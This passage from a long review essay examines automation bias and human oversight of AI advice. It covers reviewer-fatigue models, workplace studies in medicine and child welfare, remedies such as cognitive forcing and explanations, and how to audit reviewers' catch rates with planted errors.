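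Developers who inspected the exact code changes were more careful about several kinds of action, including destructive commands. Perhaps inspecting changes gives people something definite to check, or perhaps cautious people are more likely to inspect changes.

### When more requests could make review less safe

If each request makes people slightly less attentive to the next, asking for approval more often could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this trade-off. A program gives every action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and a person reviews the rest. The person's reliability is the chance that they stop a dangerous action, and it depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

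reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)]

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th, and then stays there.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the sequence. If the program sends 40 to the reviewer, including eight of the dangerous ones, the other two dangerous actions run without review. The reviewer's average reliability over 40 reviews is 94 percent, so they stop about 7.5 of the eight, and about 2.5 dangerous actions get through in total. If the program sends all 100, the reviewer sees all ten dangerous actions, but their average reliability falls to 56 percent and about 4.4 get through.

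Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The 125 actions and their risk scores provide limited data. Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases and alone decided which were dangerous, judging that 83 needed approval or blocking, a far larger share than in ordinary work. An AI model assigned the scores in unclear cases. The study also reports only moderate agreement among three "reviewers" about which actions were risky, but these were AI models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict characters, so the result is not evidence about how much people disagree.

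Everything about the human reviewer in the model is an assumption: the perfect start, the capacity, the speed of the decline, the lowest level and the absence of recovery. Even a night's rest doesn't make the reviewer less tired. Turan says that the result follows from these assumptions and that a study of real reviewers would have to confirm it.

Anthropic's testers provide a rough comparison with the model. Their reliability also fell as requests accumulated, but it started at about 17 percent instead of 100. If it fell steadily to 5 percent over the first 50 requests and then stayed there, about nine of the ten dangerous actions in the example would get through, whether the reviewer saw 40 requests or all 100. For reviewers like these, fewer requests would save time but prevent very little harm. The reduction would matter much more for people who begin by reading each request carefully,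 but researchers have not measured how quickly such people tire.

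## Does the effect hold outside the laboratory? Workplace studies and pooled results

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which errors participants would see, and nobody was harmed if an error got through. Pooling many experiments can show whether an effect recurs, but only workplace studies can show whether it still occurs when people are doing their own jobs and face the consequences.

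### What the pooled results measure

In an early pooled estimate from medicine, wrong advice from clinical decision support (software that recommends diagnoses or treatments) raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26 percent. Rosbach and colleagues credit this figure to Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*. The increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 40 percent of a set of hard cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 50 percent.

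The estimate covers only a small body of research, on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. Lyell and Coiera described the literature as fragmented, and few of the studies had tested whether people with the software made significantly more errors than a control group. They also concluded that automation bias is associated with mental load in general, not only with multitasking, which makes it a wider problem than the joystick experiments suggested. A 2012 review of 74 papers by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, cited in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, found the effect fairly consistent across fields.

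These reviews predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer and much larger synthesis that covers only generative AI. As of October 26, 2026, it pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and repeat the analysis as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves.

They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, adjusted slightly for small samples. This makes results from tests with different scales comparable. Suppose people working alone average 70 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.5 would mean that people with AI average 75.

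People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 percent of people working without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, range −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It may also slightly overstate the shortfall, because the higher of two measured averages is more likely to have been raised by chance.

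In a 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, the same researchers had found 0.64 and −0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement in direction is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is real. But results varied so much between studies that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Pooled analyses also don't measure automation bias. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right. One overseer corrects one error and accepts everything else, for a team score of 91. Another corrects six of the ten errors but changes five right answers to wrong ones, also scoring 91. The two would look equally successful in a pooled analysis, although the first caught 10 percent of the errors and the second caught 60 percent.

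The shortfall against the better of the two is just as ambiguous, because the average of −0.35 combines two different problems. If a person can accept or change an AI's answers and the team does worse than the AI, the changes must have done more harm than good, which points to under-reliance. If the team does worse than the person would have done alone, the AI has made the person's results worse, which points to over-reliance.

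Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded experiments in which researchers simulated the AI, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their mammography study. This rule is sensible for measuring how well real systems help people, but it leaves out many of the experiments in which researchers controlled exactly which advice was wrong.

### How much comes from artificial tasks

A sceptic could argue that automation bias occurs mostly when bored strangers do meaningless tasks for small payments. The best support for this argument comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025). This review of studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not.

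Five of the studies that found automation bias gave crowdworkers questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but on tasks that were not part of their work. Three tested experts on something like their real job and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the count is off by one.) All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on familiar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the other studies came from people who had no reason to review the recommendations properly.

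The pattern is striking, but it comes from about a dozen studies that differed in many ways at once. Counting studies for and against also treats a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none. Suppose 12 experts each judge five cases with wrong advice and five similar cases without advice. Even if the wrong advice cut their accuracy from 70 to 55 percent, a simple comparison would miss the effect more than half the time.

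The experiments with professionals are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the sceptical argument. Radiologists categorising mammograms on a scale they knew well still followed most of the wrong suggestions, and physicians did worse with wrong recommendations even after 20 hours of training in AI. Expertise and a familiar task are evidently not enough to protect people from wrong advice. But no patient depended on those answers either, so the experiments do not rule out a weaker version, in which experts become much more careful when the consequences are real.

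Training may matter as well. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed the cases in the aircraft experiment where the AI gave wrong advice about the aircraft that were easiest to identify. West Point cadets' odds of following that advice were about 61 percent lower than civilians', with a plausible range of 19 to 81 percent. The analysis adjusted for performance in the practice rounds, so the cadets' greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although five rounds measure skill only roughly. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

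Some of the effect may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An organisation that replaced its AI with a fallible human adviser might therefore see many of the same mistakes.

Artificial tasks probably exaggerate automation bias, though they are unlikely to have created it. We need studies of people at work to find out how much these tasks exaggerate it.

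### A chatbot that left no trace in doctors' notes

One such study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial in two busy hospitals in western China. Patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report just before the consultation. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

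Consultations were 29 percent shorter with the chatbot, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. The researchers found what they call compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote, although one would expect them to in this kind of setting. They took 876 of the doctors' notes and trained a program to tell those written after a chatbot report from those written without one. It did no better than chance (p = 0.81). The two groups of notes also did not differ significantly in the recorded history, examination, diagnoses, tests or treatments.

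The trial is good evidence against wholesale copying, but its design made copying difficult. The researchers showed doctors the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. A hospital that put the same text in the electronic record might get a different result.

The test could also have missed the influence that matters most for oversight. If the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have concluded anyway, following it would rarely change the notes. Suppose it proposed a wrong diagnosis for one patient in 20 and the doctors accepted every one. Only 5 percent of the notes would change, and a program that compares two sets of notes for general differences would probably not detect it. The researchers planted no errors, so the study did not measure how often doctors catch the chatbot's mistakes.

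Other results from the trial suggest doctors did pay attention to the chatbot's suggestions. Of the 72 doctors who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. When the notes contained a diagnosis to compare, it agreed with the chatbot's report more than 90% of the time. This might be because the chatbot was good, because the doctors followed it, or both.

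### Officials who overrode the score

Research on public officials came later than research on pilots and doctors, but it includes a rare case in which a system in real use gave wrong advice and researchers could later tell when. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. Above a certain level of risk, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

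Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed the program wrong data, including zeros in place of other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed noticeably when the county introduced the program, so they had not simply been ignoring it.

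This study is the closest the workplace literature comes to a planted-error experiment, and its result is more encouraging than most laboratory findings. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, whereas many laboratory participants had no comparable information. A worker could therefore overrule a score because the caller's account suggested a different level of risk, without suspecting a fault in the software.

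But the fault affected families with particular kinds of records rather than a random sample, and their cases may have been easier to judge from the call. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with the wrong score was not necessarily right about the child. And most of the errors were mild. The study shows that these workers exercised independent judgment, but not what share of harmful errors they would catch.

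People who override an algorithm still influence the decision, but they may use that influence badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies of risk scores that help American judges decide whom to release before trial. Reformers expected the scores to reduce jailing sharply, but researchers found either no effect or a much smaller one, largely because judges differed widely in how often they followed the recommendations. In one study, the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after courts introduced the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

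A Maryland study in the same review looked at sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences. The Greek teachers also corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones. In both cases people seem to have checked the advice against their sense of what was fair, which caught harsh errors better than lenient ones.

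### Finding polyps after AI became routine

People who come to rely on a system may also do worse when it is switched off. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on.

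The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

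A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres that had found the most adenomas before also had the largest declines, which could happen if their earlier figures had been unusually high by chance.

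The colonoscopies done with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, fewer than they had found without AI a few months earlier. If the tool works and only unaided searching had suffered, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. A change in patients or workload may have lowered detection on all days, or the doctors may have become less vigilant in general and the tool only partly made up for it. Researchers would have needed similar centres that went through the same months without AI to distinguish these explanations.

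Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted only polyps of at least five millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

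| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the tool. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change ranging from a fall of about five points to a small rise, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. The inexperienced doctors had on average about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

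The two studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors no longer had the tool, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. A doctor who knows that the tool will be back tomorrow may search less thoroughly today without having lost any ability. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could be a temporary effect of this kind, which disappears some time after the tool is removed.

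A 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies done without AI. The study compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But it took place at a single centre, its team included developers of the AI tool, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

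The evidence for a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is weak. A temporary drop in vigilance is more plausible, and it would cause trials that switch AI on and off for the same doctors to exaggerate the AI's benefit. Wang and Baiocchi criticise this trial design.

### Where the two kinds of evidence agree and clash

In both laboratory and workplace studies, average results can improve regardless of how well people check the AI. The largest workplace example is a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women,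 compared with 1.76 without it).

The trial gives much stronger evidence that AI can improve screening overall than any laboratory experiment does. It did not measure how often radiologists missed cancers that the AI had failed to flag, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which they missed more of those cancers.

Both kinds of evidence also show that people using a system may not notice that it performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial sepsis-warning program before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across thousands of patients. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had the same difficulty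 judging accuracy across 40 recordings.

The studies conflict most clearly on whether people follow wrong advice. Radiologists in an experiment mostly did, while call workers in Allegheny County often went against it. Real consequences may explain some of the difference, but so may the evidence each group had. The radiologist and the supposed AI were looking at the same image, and an ambiguous image gives a doctor little reason to overrule a confident suggestion. The call workers had separate information from the call itself. If that is the reason, an organisation cannot assume that its staff will be as independent as the call workers merely because their work is real. *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

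The type of task has not explained the differences so far. De-Arteaga and colleagues report automation bias mainly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and its opposite mainly in predictions about the future. But Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies with automation bias involved such predictions. Both patterns probably reflect which tasks researchers in each field happened to choose.

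The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop following a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues review experiments in which people preferred human forecasts despite having clear evidence that the algorithm's were better, and knowingly gave up some accuracy for some control over its output. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its output.

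Under-reliance appears at work as well as in the laboratory. The judges who departed from risk scores may be an example, although some of their departures may have been justified. The experienced Norwegian doctors may be another, because the tool that helped their junior colleagues find more polyps did not measurably help them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about software meant to improve their performance, and mention that false alarms could be exhausting. These doctors may equally have had little room to improve. Researchers could test for under-reliance in a laboratory by showing the same doctors recorded examinations with known polyps and counting how many of the software's correct markings they dismissed.

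## What healthy oversight would require: tested remedies and baselines to measure against

A remedy for over-reliance is useful only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong, rather than just making them distrust all advice more. Most remedies researchers have tested either slow people down before they accept an answer or give them more information about the answer.

### Making people think before they accept

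Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test of cognitive forcing. Participants had to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing one ingredient to replace and a substitute that tasted similar. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and others faced an obstacle before they could accept the suggestion, such as having to give their own answer first.

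| | No AI | AI with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | does not apply | 64% | 48% |

When the AI gave wrong advice with an explanation, participants did 41 percentage points worse than with no AI, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. Averaged over all meals, forcing made no difference. Its benefit was also less clear for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. Their agreement with the AI's wrong choices fell from 50 to 37 percent, which could be due to chance, while agreement among people who do enjoy such work fell from 77 to 57 percent. Participants who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by asking staff which they liked might pick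 a bad one.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. Forcing did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial either.

In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a language model. Those who consulted the model first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the model's answer first scored about nine points higher. The researchers planted no errors in the model's answers, so the trial doesn't show which order protects doctors better when the model is wrong.

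Asking doctors to answer first created a practical problem in the trial, because they pasted their answers into the model along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

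Researchers have also tested cognitive forcing on the plans that AI agents propose before starting work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before deciding, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

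People prompted to look for assumptions accepted the fewest wrong outputs and people prompted to consider a changed step accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for the tasks and participants' traits, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without prompts. The paper's summary calls the assumptions prompt the most effective at reducing over-reliance, which is too strong given these results. Participants thought the question about a changed step was more helpful.

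Cognitive forcing may help in some tasks, but an organisation can't assume it will work for its own tasks. Even when it doesn't improve decisions, it leaves a useful record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the answer

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The tasks in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) probably meet this condition. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, with suggestions from an AI. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation, which was meant to make them work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation, but more than people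 who saw all of it.

A diagnosis from a scan is harder to verify. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's own mistakes uncorrected. The ranges in the table show how the results varied depending on whether the explanation was also right.

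| What radiologists saw | Gain over no AI, in points | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 5.0 (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five likeliest diagnoses | 2.5 (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. It clearly did better than the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94 percent of the time with flawed reasoning and 91 percent with sound reasoning, so they may not have been checking the reasoning very closely. Compared with a bare answer, the reasoning seems to have helped more by leading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses than by helping them reject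 wrong ones.

The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of cases, against 75 percent), but the format's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The reasoning group saw only four wrong diagnoses in 20 cases, too few to show how well this format would protect radiologists from errors in general.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options made it seem there were no others. The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

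### Showing where the AI tends to fail

An overseer who knows which of an AI's answers are likely to be wrong can concentrate on those. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested ways of providing this information. They asked 272 members of the public to guess whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, job and education. The AI was right about 32 of the 40 people (80 percent).

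| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer, and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answer, and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler program to sort people into groups by how often the AI was right about them. The last two groups of participants scored significantly higher than participants without AI. Stating only the overall accuracy did not produce a significant improvement, which makes sense because it doesn't show which answers to doubt. But participants who saw accuracy on similar people scored only 2.5 points higher than those who saw just the AI's answer, and a rough calculation puts the plausible range at about −1 to 6.

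The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra information was an accurate warning for four of them and falsely reassuring for the other four. When the AI's accuracy on similar people was low, the odds that participants followed the wrong answer were about 45 percent lower than for people who saw only the answer. When that accuracy was misleadingly high, the odds were nearly twice as high as for people who saw only the answer. Confidence scores had the same two effects. An organisation would need to know how often such information is misleading before showing it to overseers.

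In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use the results of a 272-person study to recommend giving physicians information about similar past cases. They describe this information as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The figures from Behzad and colleagues don't support that description. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people followed its confident errors more often than those who saw only its answer, and not significantly less often than those who saw its confidence. Physicians might also use such information differently from members of the public guessing incomes.

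### Training and accountability

The evidence on training is thin. In Skitka's study, explaining automation bias to students reduced only one of the two kinds of error, and the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group for comparison.

Medical schools have tried for longer to train doctors out of reasoning errors unrelated to AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals taught about such errors made fewer mistakes in written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. In another study, teaching medical students to use cognitive forcing on themselves did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Training can evidently help with particular mistakes that the teacher has anticipated, but it is less clear that a general warning to be critical helps much.

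In the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people relied less on automation when they were held accountable for accuracy. In the film quizzes, paying people for right answers restored part of the accuracy lost to bad advice. In both cases people were accountable for being right, whereas an organisation that blames staff only when they overrule a correct AI would be rewarding agreement.

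### Two standards that can disagree

An organisation needs a standard to judge whether any of these remedies has worked well enough. Schlicker and colleagues propose two, one comparing the human-AI team with the AI alone and the other comparing it with the unassisted person. The same overseer can meet one standard and fail the other, and which one they meet depends on how good the AI is.

Suppose an overseer catches 50 percent of the AI's errors, wrongly changes 5 percent of its correct answers, and would be right 75 percent of the time without the AI.

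| AI right | Team right | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.8% | No | Yes |
| 80% | 86.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 72.5% | Yes | No |

The doctors in Everett's trial resembled the top row. They scored 75 percent without AI and 82 or 85 percent with it, while the model alone scored 87 percent, though this lead could be due to chance. The physicians in the heart-sound trial resembled the bottom row once their AI began to fail.

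A human overseer and an AI are more accurate together than the AI alone only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce. An AI that is right 95 percent of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the share of errors the overseer corrects must be more than 19 times the share of right answers they wrongly override. An overseer who wrongly overrides 2 percent of right answers must therefore correct more than 38 percent of errors to improve accuracy. Meeting this threshold becomes harder as the AI improves, even if the overseer remains as skilled and careful as before.

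The second standard has a different weakness. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the person 75 percent, someone who approves everything without looking will meet it easily. An organisation could therefore meet the standard while its overseers contribute nothing, and would find this out only when the AI failed.

Both standards also count every mistake equally. In the top row, the overseer corrects 2.5 errors per 100 outputs and introduces 4.75. If each AI error does ten times as much harm as each overseer error, the review still prevents far more harm than it causes. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as making harm less likely or less severe, so an organisation should weigh mistakes by their consequences before deciding that its overseers are making things worse.

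### When there is no right answer

Neither standard applies to choices such as how to weight the farms in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, where both options were defensible. In such cases, an organisation can ask whether the person's approval shows that they judged the question separately. This matters if, for example, a regulator treats two experts' agreement as stronger evidence than one expert's opinion.

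An organisation could measure how much an agent sways people's choices by randomly choosing which option the agent argues for, as the researchers did. Measuring the effect to within 20 percentage points takes roughly 96 decisions, and to within 10 points roughly 385. Secretly instructing an agent to take sides in real work would be hard to justify, so the organisation should use practice tasks or tell staff that the agent's position is sometimes random.

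An expert who changes their mind after hearing a good argument may make a better decision, so oversight need not eliminate the agent's influence. But an organisation that needs an independent view can ask for the expert's choice and reasons before the agent gives its own, and keep that record whatever the expert finally decides. The final decision is a poor substitute for that record, because participants in the farming trial who had taken a position often gave it up when the agent disagreed.

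### What to measure, and when

An organisation can't tell whether people have become worse at checking an AI's work unless it knows how well they did before. Before introducing the AI, it has to measure how well staff do the work alone. Later unaided tests are still useful, but the AI will already have influenced the people taking them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows why a baseline is useful. On 736 answers from 46 physicians, accuracy was 70.8 percent without AI and 82.6 percent with a language model. A hospital with only the second figure might be satisfied and miss the considerable over-reliance and under-reliance that came with the gain. The researchers could measure both because the physicians had also answered without the model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only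 65 percent of the time (plausible range 51 to 78 percent). When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted its answer 64 percent of the time.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What a worse figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | Staff do a sample of cases alone, before launch and every few months | Skills have declined, or the cases are harder |
| Catch rate | Planted errors in ordinary work | People check less well, or the errors are subtler |
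| False override rate | Independent experts recheck the outputs that staff changed | Staff distrust the AI or misunderstand it |
| AI's error rate | Independent experts recheck a random sample of its outputs | The AI is failing |
| Time per case | Work records | Staff are rushed, or have become faster |

These measures are most useful together. If accuracy without AI holds steady while the catch rate falls, staff probably still have the skill but are not using it, and a lighter workload might help more than a training course. If both fall, staff may need practice. Time per case can help explain a change in the catch rate but cannot replace measuring the catch rate itself, since a quick review may still be a good one.

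A radiologist reading one scan at a time cannot collect this information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing individual outputs as they appear from monitoring the system's performance over many cases, which is a job for other people. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction across many patients.

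The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. The online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught most swapped digits and similar mistakes, but missed most errors that could be spotted only with knowledge of the rules. A company that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how well its staff catch the AI's errors. The best source of planted errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes, and catch rates should be measured separately for each important kind.

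### How many planted errors are enough

The number needed to estimate a catch rate depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *n* is the number of planted errors, *p* is the expected catch rate and *m* is the margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a catch rate of 60 percent and a margin of 10 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 93. Halving the margin to 5 points raises *n* to about 369, because *n* is inversely proportional to the square of *m*.

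Detecting a decline in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch takes more planted errors than measuring that share once, because both the earlier and later figures are uncertain. An organisation would need about 170 planted errors in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 45 percent.

A perfect result can also mislead when the test is small. If staff miss a share *q* of all errors, the chance that they miss none of *n* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5 percent until *q* reaches roughly 3/*n*. A team that catches all 30 planted errors might therefore still miss nearly 10 percent in the long run. To show that it misses less than 1 percent, it would have to catch about 300 in a row.

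These calculations treat every planted error as independent. If ten reviewers see about nine errors each and some reviewers are much better than others, 93 errors provide less information about how other reviewers would do. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the organisation would need about 170 errors for the same precision. Nine errors per reviewer are also far too few to tell whether someone missed errors through carelessness or bad luck.

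Before the audit starts, the organisation should decide which results will make it act. Suppose it requires a catch rate of 60 percent and plants 93 errors. Staff whose true catch rate is 60 percent would catch 47 or fewer only about 4 percent of the time. A result that low is a good reason to reduce workloads, retrain staff or limit the AI's use. If managers choose the threshold after seeing the result, they may be tempted to explain away a bad one.

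### Why the audit may change what it measures

If errors are rare in ordinary work, planted errors should be rare too. If 2 percent of outputs contain a planted error, reviewers would have to check 4,650 outputs to encounter 93 of them. A team that reviews 1,000 outputs a week would need about five weeks, while one person reviewing 200 a week would need a little over five months. Planting more errors would give an answer sooner but would also make reviewers more alert.

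Even 2 percent may be a lot, because if the AI itself is wrong 1 percent of the time, the audit triples the number of errors that staff see. They may then check more carefully, which helps while the audit continues. But the measured catch rate would then overstate how well staff catch errors in a department without an audit, or in the same department after the audit ends.

Airports already do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was not real. Screeners look for a limited range of dangerous objects, which software can draw convincingly. It is much harder to write a subtle legal error that a competent lawyer should catch and that other lawyers agree is wrong.

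Staff may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style, their timing or implausible patient details. They would then do well in the audit without getting better at finding real errors. An organisation can check for this by having a second group of experts search ordinary outputs for real mistakes. If staff catch 80 percent of planted errors but only 40 percent of similar real ones, the audit is too easy. The organisation can also ask staff to guess which outputs contained planted errors and see whether they do better than chance.

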